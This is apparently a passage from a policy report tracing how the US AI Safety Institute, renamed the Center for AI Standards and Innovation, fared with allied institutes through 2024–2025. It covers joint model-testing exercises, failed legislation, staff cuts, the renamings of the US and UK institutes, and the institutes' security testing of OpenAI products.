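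The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also agreed a *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). In it, they explain that advanced systems have capabilities across so many contexts that people can use or misuse them in ways that are hard to predict, measure or mitigate. They agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve many kinds of stakeholder. Few people would dispute these qualities, so the list settled little by itself and was a starting point for later work. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office and the UK coordinated the statement, which suggests that the Network could get at least some of its drafting done without American leadership.

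Money came with the launch, though less of it than the announcement might suggest. Governments and foundations pledged "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content:

| Funder | Pledge (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million in one fiscal year |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42 million a year |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
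| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The headline figure matches the pledges only if one year of the four-year Korean pledge is counted, which gives $11.27 million. Counting all four years gives $16.67 million. The American pledge was the largest for a single year, but it covered general AI capacity building in countries where USAID worked, including work on synthetic content. The next administration dismantled USAID within months.

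The governments said they would direct their money through their own agencies and programmes, so the Australian and Korean projects could go ahead whatever happened in Washington. This was prudent, and it also meant no partner government could say that losing the US institute had stranded its investment.

On the same day, the Commerce Department announced that the institute would chair a new taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce may have protected the institute better than the Network did. Its member agencies have budgets, security clearances and supporters in Congress. If they came to rely on the institute's tests, they could object to its closure from inside the government, which allied governments could not do.

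### The first joint exercise

The Network also presented a completed joint testing exercise in San Francisco. In October and November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and their technical staff had met weekly to exchange information. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise.

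The institutes chose three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains primary-school maths word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, so it shows how readily a model makes up an answer. MMMLU contains questions in fourteen languages. The institutes acknowledged that the first two were probably saturated, meaning that good models already score close to the maximum, but used them anyway because they wanted to find out whether three teams running the same test would get the same result.

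At first the teams' results did not match. On the mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. Singapore still got 89.9 per cent, while the United States got 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that the gap came from differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it allowed the model to write. Once the teams had corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

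| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, before correction | 89.9% | – | – |
| Mathematics problems, final | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Debugging could not remove the difference in scores on the reading test, because it came from the teams' deliberate choices. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The Americans wrote more prescriptive ones, tuned them to the benchmark, and had the model reason step by step. Their F1 score, which combines how much of the correct answer a model gives with how much of what it gives is correct, was more than nine points above the British one for the same model on the same questions. Neither score is wrong. The American score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British score is closer to what it does with little help.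 A government that sees only the scores could easily think they came from two different models.

Only the US institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute gave the model worked examples in English for every language, which may have lowered its scores in the others. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests. So the Network had something to offer the US, which has less reason than Kenya or Singapore to build good tests in other languages.

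The exercise was a useful first try at a common method, and Singapore's corrected score is a fair example of what an institute gains from having partners. But the exercise gave the allies little reason to defend the US institute. The model was open, the benchmarks were public, and the teams used British and Singaporean software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. Without the Americans, the other members could have repeated everything except the comparison with the American results.

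### Predictions after the election

Trump's platform described the executive order as hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. It was unclear what he would do about the institute, and his transition team gave no answer to O'Brien and Ortutay (2024), who covered the opening day for the Associated Press in *US gathers allies to talk AI safety*. Raimondo told the meeting that the institute was not a regulator and that AI safety did not serve one party's interests over the other's. Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis expected no "180" in the institute's work, because the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had overlapped on AI more than their rhetoric suggested.

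Stephanie Haven, a technology policy fellow at Berkeley, was less confident. In *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy* (2024), published on the day the meeting opened, she called the Network's position "precarious". Her evidence was that Trump had left the Paris climate agreement and threatened to leave NATO.

She thought the Network could survive if it changed to suit him. It should set clear criteria for membership, with tiers that would allow some contact with China without admitting it as a full member. It should put catastrophic risks first, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and perhaps monitor the use of computing power to detect the training of very capable models. It should give bias and fairness lower priority, since both Trump and Elon Musk had denounced such work. It should present itself as a place to exchange testing methods and avoid anything that looked like regulation.

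Haven relied heavily on Musk's long-standing worry about catastrophic risk, and so on the assumption that a personal adviser would shape policy on AI testing. More importantly, she wanted the foreign members to adapt to Washington so that it would stay, and she never suggested that they might make it harder to leave. If she judged the balance of power correctly, the Network was from the day it opened a weak means of restraining the United States, and it was likely to adapt to American preferences before it could influence them.

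A month later, Sahu and Mohanty (2024) were more hopeful. In *What's Next for U.S. AI Policy?*, written for Carnegie India, they said the Network "may remain functional" under Trump and the US institute's position "appears secure". They knew Trump disliked multilateral bodies, but were confident because the institute had bipartisan support and strategic value. They also argued, in his own terms, that if nobody evaluated American models at home, institutes in Britain, the EU, Singapore and elsewhere would.

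The second half of that argument is weaker than it looks. British testers had examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the US institute had any agreement with Anthropic, so foreign governments did not need a gap in American testing to start evaluating American models. Almost everywhere, they did need the companies' consent. The exception is the EU, whose AI Office has powers under the AI Act and would use them whether or not the United States had an institute. A domestic institute is useful because it gives the US government its own results to compare with foreign ones, but it doesn't prevent foreign testing.

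As for support in both parties, it was real. It had yet to produce a law.

### Losing influence and facing retaliation

Two claims about foreign governments are easily confused. One is that the United States would lose influence if it had no institute, because others would write the testing methods and standards that American companies later had to follow. The other is that allied governments would retaliate. The United States could lose influence without any hostility from abroad, because foreign officials would only have to continue their work without Americans taking part.

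The institute's supporters in Washington argued that it helped preserve American influence. On 29 July 2024 more than 45 organisations wrote to the leaders of the responsible Senate and House committees. The letter came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes the letter's warning that without such an institute the country risked "ceding leadership to other countries (allies and adversaries alike)". The words in brackets treat allies such as Britain and Japan as competitors alongside China, at least in setting standards.

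The second letter, dated 21 October, went to the leaders of both parties in both chambers. SIIA (2024), a software trade association that signed it, published the text. The more than 60 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Lockheed Martin, asked Congress to put the institute in statute before the end of the year. They wrote that the United States could lead multilateral work through its own institute or risk "letting other countries write the rules". Most of the letter is about American innovation, leadership and security. The signatories did not suggest that a partner government would take offence if Congress did nothing.

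CSIS made the most concrete version of the influence argument. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office had until 2 May 2025 to produce codes of practice for developers of the most powerful models, nearly all of them American. The Office might draw on the Network's work for these codes if it considered that work mature enough. Through the Network, American officials could help shape the rules before they reached American companies, and they would still have direct contact with the Office if it chose a different approach. Microsoft, which had signed the October letter, funded the CSIS paper and had an obvious interest in American influence over the European rules it faced. The reasoning is still sound, but it concerns only one regulator, and Washington could also press the Commission through diplomacy and trade talks.

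Speakers at the San Francisco meeting feared that China would write the rules for AI. According to TIME, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road".

Neither the letters nor the analyses of late 2024 argued that allies would retaliate. The letters are weaker evidence of what people expected, because lobbyists who wanted Republican votes would probably not have told Congress that foreigners would punish it, even if they believed so. Think tanks had more freedom to make the argument, but CSIS and Carnegie India didn't make it either. The simplest explanation is that few people in this debate expected allies to retaliate.

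An administration could have agreed with the entire October letter and still dropped the word "safety", along with any research that mattered mainly to foreign partners. To argue that allies relied on the institute, the advocates would have had to name joint work that other governments couldn't do without, and there was little such work in the autumn of 2024.

### The two bills

Both letters supported legislation already before Congress. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, led the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*. Either bill would have given the institute a basis in law, and both mentioned allies, though in different terms.

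The Senate bill went further and would have required NIST to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" within 90 days. The institute's functions would have included sharing good practice with allies, coordinating with them on building test environments, and working with its foreign counterparts to make research and the testing of standards compatible across borders. A separate section would have made the influence argument a legal duty by directing the head of NIST to seek "alliances or coalitions" with like-minded governments, partly to get international bodies to adopt standards developed in the United States.

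The committee trimmed the bill's provisions on allies before reporting it in December. The April 2024 version had included sharing data on vulnerabilities and incidents with international partners, and had required support for joint research with other countries. The committee removed both. The reported text also barred China from any coalition until the US Trade Representative found that China had met its commitments to the World Trade Organization.

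The statute would have made the US institute safe, but another clause could have made the institute a less useful partner to Britain, its closest ally. If a developer gave the institute material and called it confidential, only the developer and the institute were to have access. Read literally, this would have stopped the institute from passing such material to its British partner, regardless of the memorandum's terms on sharing information. The drafters probably wanted to reassure companies, and they might have added an exception if they had noticed this effect.

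The House bill was less demanding. NIST would have had to set up its centre only if it had the money, since the duty was "subject to the availability of appropriations". Engagement with corresponding bodies "among allies and partners" was optional, as one of the activities the centre "may" include, so a director could legally have dropped it. The bill authorised $10 million for one year, while CSIS put the British institute's budget at about £50 million a year. The whole section was to expire after six years.

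The House bill would also have changed the institute's name to the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of AI, preferred the Senate's name in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* because it matched those of similar bodies abroad and would signal "solidarity within the international research community". But the group preferred the House bill's approach to China because it left room for technical contact. The House bill had sponsors from both parties and endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Policy, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Some of the institute's strongest supporters in Washington were therefore willing to drop both "safety" and "institute" from its name in return for a statute, nine months before the Commerce Department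 renamed it.

They got neither the name nor the statute. The House committee approved its bill on 11 September 2024, and the American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* records no further action. FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* shows that the Senate bill reached the calendar on 18 December but did not get a floor vote. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, seventeen days before Trump took office.

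## January to June 2025: the US institute is cut back and renamed

Both bills had failed, so the US institute existed only by a decision of the Commerce Department when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Biden's order on AI, one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation did not close the institute, because the department had set it up itself, but Trump also ordered two reviews that could affect it. His domestic and economic policy advisers were to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders. His national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. One of those memoranda had made the institute the government's main contact for voluntary model testing.

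The institute soon had no senior official to speak for it. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had left at the start of the year to run a private standards body. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February after a year in the post. Reuters' report of her departure, carried by Insurance Journal (2025), credited her with the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and with the institute's work with its counterparts abroad. She wrote on LinkedIn that she was confident the institute's future was bright.

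### The Paris summit

The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park continued in Paris on 10 and 11 February, with around 100 countries attending. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cited unnamed people close to the planning who said the administration had cancelled the trips of officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including institute staff. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included two advisers from the White House science office. The institute had taken the chair of the Network in San Francisco less than three months earlier, but officials from partner institutes who went to Paris would have found none of its staff there.

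GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reported that Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He had come to talk about opportunity. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, complained about the costs that two European Union laws on online services and privacy imposed on smaller companies, and said American AI must stay free of ideological bias. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which most listeners took to mean China. He left before the French president's closing address.

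Dozens of countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for open, ethical, safe and trustworthy AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British prime minister's spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The British government thought the text did too little, at least on security, whereas Vance feared that governments would do too much about AI. Still, the two governments with the most advanced testing institutes had stood apart from most of their partners on the same day.

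### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February, three days after the summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

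It is unclear how much this changed. Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In the speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle presented the absence of work on bias as what the institute's scientists were already doing. He also kept a subject that most people in the field would class as safety, saying that the researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control and that losing control of very advanced systems would be catastrophic.

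Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, overstates the case in arguing that the British and American institutes now focus only on security risks, given Kyle's remarks about human control. The paper is more convincing on the social effects of AI. The British institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to unequal outcomes and public accountability.

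Rachovitsa reads the British renaming as alignment with Washington, and the timing and wording both support this. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit declaration in Paris. The two subjects Kyle ruled out, bias and freedom of speech, were the two on which Vance had attacked other governments. MacKenzie's comment for the advocacy group ARI, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, made the same connection. However, the US institute still had "safety" in its name, so if Britain was aligning itself, it was guessing what Washington would do.

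Others saw the British renaming as a domestic choice. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeated TechCrunch's observation that the government's growth programme, the Plan for Change, did not contain the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group critical of the AI industry, saw the British government turning towards the use of advanced AI in defence. Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, writing that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body and that other programmes in his department dealt with bias.

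The minister's explanation doesn't settle the matter, because he would have given it in either case. On the day of the name change, the government also announced a new team with the Home Office, joint work with the defence laboratory and an agreement with Anthropic. These must have taken longer to arrange than the three days since the Paris summit, so the summit can hardly have caused the change, though Trump's election three months earlier could have influenced it. Most likely, ministers already wanted an institute tied to security and growth, and saw that the new name would also be welcome in Washington. No public document shows that the American government asked for it.

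### Planned cuts and actual cuts

On 19 February, five days after Kyle's speech, the US institute seemed about to lose most of its staff. Reporters learned that NIST was preparing to dismiss its probationary employees, who are typically in their first year or two in a job and are easier to remove than permanent staff. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) put the number at 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises US semiconductor manufacturing and research. Axios wrote that the cuts meant the institute was "gutted".

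Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but that officials had not made a final decision on the numbers. It said only that the institute's staff "could" face cuts. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. A government-wide rule on probationary employees could therefore have removed most of the staff without anyone deciding to close the institute.

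The actual cut came on 3 March. Axios (2025) confirmed that 73 probationary staff had lost their jobs at NIST, about 15 per cent of the number first reported. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals but described the 42 as people hired under the CHIPS Act, which had given NIST special powers to recruit scientists and engineers. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with the claim that no technical staff lost their jobs.

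The institute itself probably lost few or no people in this round, since Axios' sources had said all its employees had technical expertise. The figure of 73 covers only dismissals, so it excludes anyone who resigned or took a buyout after weeks of waiting to be fired.

The institute's work was changing too. NIST ran a consortium of outside scientists and organisations that worked with the institute under a standard research agreement, and in early March, according to Biometric Update, it sent members a new version. Smith (2025), relaying a report by Wired, wrote that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The old agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs. So the repurposing began at least three months before the renaming.

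### From safety institute to standards center

In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the change was expected within days. According to a source who had seen an early draft of the press release, the office would keep largely the same responsibilities, including its engagement with other countries.

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with other changes. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had no regulatory powers, so it is unclear which of its activities he meant. The department then listed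 six tasks for the center, which the table compares with the institute's earlier work.

| Area | Before June 2025 | Statement of 3 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary tests of biological and cyber capabilities, software skills and safeguards | Voluntary tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | Published tests covered American models | Assess adversaries' models, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
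| Guidelines | Safety, security and testing | Security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authentication and watermarking | Not listed |
| Other US agencies | Chaired a taskforce with defence, energy and security bodies | Coordinate with the same kinds of agency and the White House science office |
| Other countries | Joint tests and shared methods; chaired the Network | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation; seek American dominance of standards |

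The core of the testing survived. Officials from the UK institute could still compare results on hacking or biology with Americans doing the same work, under the same kind of voluntary agreement with developers. The word "demonstrable" narrowed what else the office might study. Rachovitsa objects that a risk remains speculative until somebody researches it, so an office that studies only demonstrated risks will tend to confirm that the others are speculative. This criticism is fair, though the department introduced its examples with "such as", and a determined director could have added to them.

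The omission of work on AI-generated content affected partners more directly. Watermarking, which labels AI output so that people can recognize it, had been a large part of the vision Kelly described for the institute in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Australia and South Korea, which had pledged money for research on AI-generated content, could continue alone but could no longer count on American help. Kelly had also spoken of "fundamental research" when she took the job, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, but Lutnick's department mentioned only "collaborative research" on harnessing and securing commercial systems.

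The institute's work abroad changed most. It would now represent the United States to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The institute had also considered American commercial interests under Kelly, when, Nextgov reported, it talked to allied governments about a level playing field on which companies could operate globally. But Kelly's institute had tried to persuade other governments to adopt common methods, while its successor was to defend American companies against some of the same governments.

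The department named no country, but the European Union is the most obvious target, because it had passed the most demanding AI law and Vance had criticised its other technology laws in Paris. The EU's AI Office, which enforces that law, was also a member of the Network, so from June the American member had instructions to resist regulation that another member existed partly to enforce. Britain had no comparable law, so it had less to fear from the new task.

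In his statement, Lutnick fully adopted the 2024 argument about influence, with "dominance" of standards as the aim. He did not mention the memorandum with Britain, the Network or joint testing exercises, and the department neither renewed those commitments nor withdrew from them.

### What allied governments said

There is no easily found record of an allied government protesting publicly. Reports by Axios, Bloomberg and Fortune on the planned cuts quote American advocacy groups, senators and unnamed officials but mention no such protest. An allied government may have objected in a parliamentary answer in Ottawa, Canberra, Tokyo or Seoul, or in a remark to a local newspaper that went unnoticed in Washington, though the American press would probably have reported a loud complaint from a major partner.

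Britain had an obvious chance to show concern when Kyle wrote to Onwurah, five days after the first reports that the US institute faced deep staff cuts. He described the British institute's partners at some length, but all of them were British, and he did not mention the US institute. His letter was about a change of name at home, so he had no duty to raise American staffing, but he could have signalled in a sentence that Britain relied on its American partner. In the matching statement to the House of Lords, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the government again justified the change on the grounds of national security and protecting citizens from crime.

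British testers also had little to complain about at that point, because their access to American models had continued through the change of president and the renaming of their own institute. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it said that both institutes had tested the model beforehand. Kyle had told his institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and in Munich he made allies a new offer to share the results, which he said Britain could not discuss publicly.

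The closest thing to open criticism came from South Korea. According to Rachovitsa, the director of the Korean institute responded to the tensions over the new American and British policies by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The director spoke as a scientist defending a field of research and made no threat, and the Korean government does not seem to have made one afterwards.

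Rachovitsa also reports that the United States and Britain proposed a new name for the Network and that the proposal failed, but gives no date and does not identify who refused. If the account is accurate, allied governments resisted Washington in 2025, but over the name of a body that they belonged to and that needed their agreement. They had no veto over an office in the Commerce Department. Their resistance was also temporary, since the Network dropped "safety" from its name that December. The United States stayed out of the second and third joint testing exercises, which Britain helped to lead.

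The public record shows who lobbied for the institute, but it is weaker evidence that allies didn't, because a private call from a British official to someone at the Commerce Department would probably have left no public trace.

### Why the institute survived

The administration made two decisions about the institute in these months, and the evidence for each is different. Around the start of March, it decided not to dismiss the institute's staff. By June, it had decided to keep the office and give it new work.

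Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported on 4 March that the first decision, to spare the institute, was due to pushback from Congress, general support in the technology industry and the technical expertise of the institute's staff. It did not list foreign governments among the reasons. (DOGE, the "Department of Government Efficiency", was the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led.)

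The support in Congress came from the president's own party. Axios (2025) reported on 27 February, citing unnamed sources, that Republican senators including Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran were resisting plans to gut "the agency", which could mean NIST as a whole. They had some leverage, because government funding was due to run out on 14 March and the administration needed votes. But they weren't defending the institute as it was. Young had said he would change its name or rewrite his bill to meet anyone's concerns, and was waiting to see the administration's plan before reintroducing the bill. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and had blocked the bill in 2024, was hostile. His spokesman said committee Republicans saw the institute as the product of an "alarmist notion" that AI is unsafe. Such pressure could save an office while leaving its tasks open to negotiation,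 which is roughly what happened.

Industry's support continued, but more quietly. Leading AI developers had signed the October 2024 letter to Congress. The eight signatories of the 10 March 2025 letter to Lutnick, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), were all trade associations, think tanks or advocacy groups. They warned that downsizing NIST would harm American leadership in AI, but they accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach" and never named the institute. They briefly praised NIST's work on "international harmonization" but did not mention obligations to partners. ARI had sent its own letter the week before, which explicitly supported the institute, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025).

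The 10 March letter also came a week after the dismissals, so it cannot explain why they were so few. The AI companies' behaviour is better evidence of demand. No company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments by late February, and it emerged in March that Musk's company, xAI, had signed an unannounced agreement with the institute under Biden. Some former officials saw this as a good sign for the institute's future, though nobody has shown that Musk protected it. But not all businesses wanted more safety work. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's Paris speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as a safety problem.

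Technical expertise may have mattered more than lobbying. If Axios was right that NIST dismissed no technical staff, the institute's employees were spared by the same rule as the agency's other technical staff, and nobody needed to make a special case for them. A court ruling may also have helped. A federal judge in California had ruled that the government's personnel office had no authority to order other agencies to fire people, and the office had then told agencies that it was not requiring dismissals. The ruling named agencies other than NIST, which still dismissed 73 people. But the pressure to fire nearly 500 had weakened between the first reports and the final list, which could explain part of the gap between the two numbers.

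What Lutnick kept helps explain the June decision. Five of the six tasks concern security or foreign rivals in some way, and two are about adversaries' AI systems. In February, when the institute's future was uncertain, Axios' sources said it was still studying national security issues with the most advanced models. The bodies it must now coordinate with include the defence and intelligence agencies that joined its taskforce in 2024. No official has said publicly that these agencies asked for the institute to be kept, but the administration preserved the part of its work they could use.

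The June list also closely fits concern about China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful reasoning model for free in January, and Nvidia's shares had fallen 17 per cent in response. When the cuts were reported in February, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called them "a gift to China", and Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat who had co-sponsored Young's bill, said weakening NIST would cede ground to China. Their remarks show that the institute's defenders expected this argument to work on the administration. The June list included looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, which suggests that the argument worked or that officials had reached the same view on their own.

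Lutnick may not have needed much persuading. At his confirmation hearing in late January, weeks before the reported cuts, he had called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and said the United States should set light-touch standards for AI that the world would follow. A secretary with that view had a reason to keep a standards office and would have disliked only its association with Biden and with regulation. After the June announcement, Carson credited support from both parties, industry and the public. MacKenzie published Carson's comment in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* for ARI, which had campaigned for the institute and wanted its campaign to have mattered. Even so, Carson didn't mention foreign partners, though he could have credited them too without playing down the campaign.

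Of these explanations, allied ties have the weakest evidence. The administration dropped most of a plan that would have emptied the institute, and the objectors named by journalists with sources inside the government were all American. The pattern of changes also counts against a hidden allied role. If the administration had kept the institute because partners relied on it, it would presumably have protected the work those partners shared. Instead it kept the institute's staff away from Paris, stayed out of the Network's next exercises and rewrote the international task to suit American companies. The cyber and biological testing did continue, and an ally could have privately asked for only that, but the administration had its own reasons to continue it.

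## July to December 2025: technical work goes on while the US–UK technology deal is suspended

When Howard Lutnick kept the US institute open in June 2025, he gave it new tasks and did not mention the governments it had been working with. Its staff continued to work with some of them over the next six months. In September President Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed a technology deal with a clause on the two countries' institutes. In that clause, the Trump administration told Britain in writing that it meant to keep working through the US institute. In December the administration suspended the deal to get trade concessions. What happened to the clause is a fair test of how far an ally can rely on such a promise.

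### Joint tests without the Americans

After San Francisco, the Network ran two more joint testing exercises, and the United States does not appear among the participants in either.

The second exercise measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which is dated Paris, 11–12 February. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) adds Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, which brings the list to every network member except the United States.

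Nobody seems to have published an explanation for the US institute's absence from the second exercise. The administration had reportedly kept the institute's staff away from the Paris summit that same week, but the dates don't quite fit a single decision behind both absences. The first exercise had taken about two months. If the second took as long, the members began it in December 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, and the US institute may have stayed out for its own reasons.

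That excuse does not apply to the third exercise, which the members published in July 2025, six months into the new administration. The exercise, which had two strands, tested models working as agents. It was the largest the members had run, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers wrote or collected about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools for the agents to use, and ran the tests in nine languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. They tested two models, identified only as A and B. Two other models judged from the record of each agent's actions whether it had behaved safely. People from the participating countries then checked these judgments in their own languages.

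The agents did badly, with a best pass rate in any language of about 57 per cent for Model A and about 35 per cent for Model B. The rate reached 60 to 70 per cent for a few combinations of model and risk. In the earlier exercise, where models only had to hold a conversation, the best results were around 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough indication that agents are harder to keep safe. Safeguards worked slightly better in English overall, but for some risks they worked as well or better in other languages.

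The judges were also unreliable. The two disagreed with the human checkers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. An institute testing agents in Korean or Kiswahili therefore still needs speakers of those languages, and a network of ten members can supply them more easily than any single institute.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand. British, Australian and EU staff ran two open-source models on two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. They started with common settings: ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Each team then varied different settings to see which ones affected the score. Doubling the token limit led to almost no additional successes. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance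 and had little effect on the other's. The teams also found that the models had run into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have been too low. These findings are useful for planning more consequential tests, but two models and a handful of variations are weak evidence for general rules.

American staff would have had something to add, since the US institute had run Cybench on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in the autumn of 2024 and had as much experience with that benchmark as anyone in the Network. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) highlights the EU AI Office's role as one of the three bodies that ran the hacking tests. The other members missed the US institute's expertise but could still hold their largest exercise without it, which gave them less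 reason to protest about what was happening in Washington.

### The Vancouver meeting

The Americans did attend the Network's meeting in Vancouver, for which the members had prepared those results. It was held in the week of 14 July, alongside a large machine-learning conference. It was the first meeting since Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the new names had prompted speculation about the Network's direction, according to Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*.

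The Australian Department of Industry lists the United States among the governments represented and names Mark Latonero in its photograph of the group. NIST's *Mark Latonero (Fed)* (2022), a staff page last updated in April 2024, lists him as the US institute's head of international engagement, though his title may have changed by the time of the photograph. He had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House. The Trump administration had rewritten the institute's international task, but it sent someone the partners already knew.

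The United States still held the chair in July. In an interview afterwards, the head of the South Korean institute said that the members had agreed to keep collaborating on safety research although their governments' approaches were diverging, and that Britain would take over as chair after November. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) also reported that the members had discussed renaming the Network to follow the British and American name changes, and that some had opposed it. This is presumably the failed proposal that Rachovitsa attributes to Britain and the United States. The objectors' names are not public.

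Australia and Canada used the occasion to publish a research agenda they had led for the Network on managing the risks of AI-generated content. Lutnick's department had left that subject off the US institute's list of tasks six weeks earlier. The two governments do not seem to have complained about the omission. They continued the work themselves, which was easier than protesting but did nothing to protect the American programme.

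### Testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's products

British and American testers had more to do with each other outside the Network, in their work on the products of OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes what each institute did for the company that year. In July the US institute looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It had early access, then tested the released version and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its staff met OpenAI's about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards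 and other non-public material.

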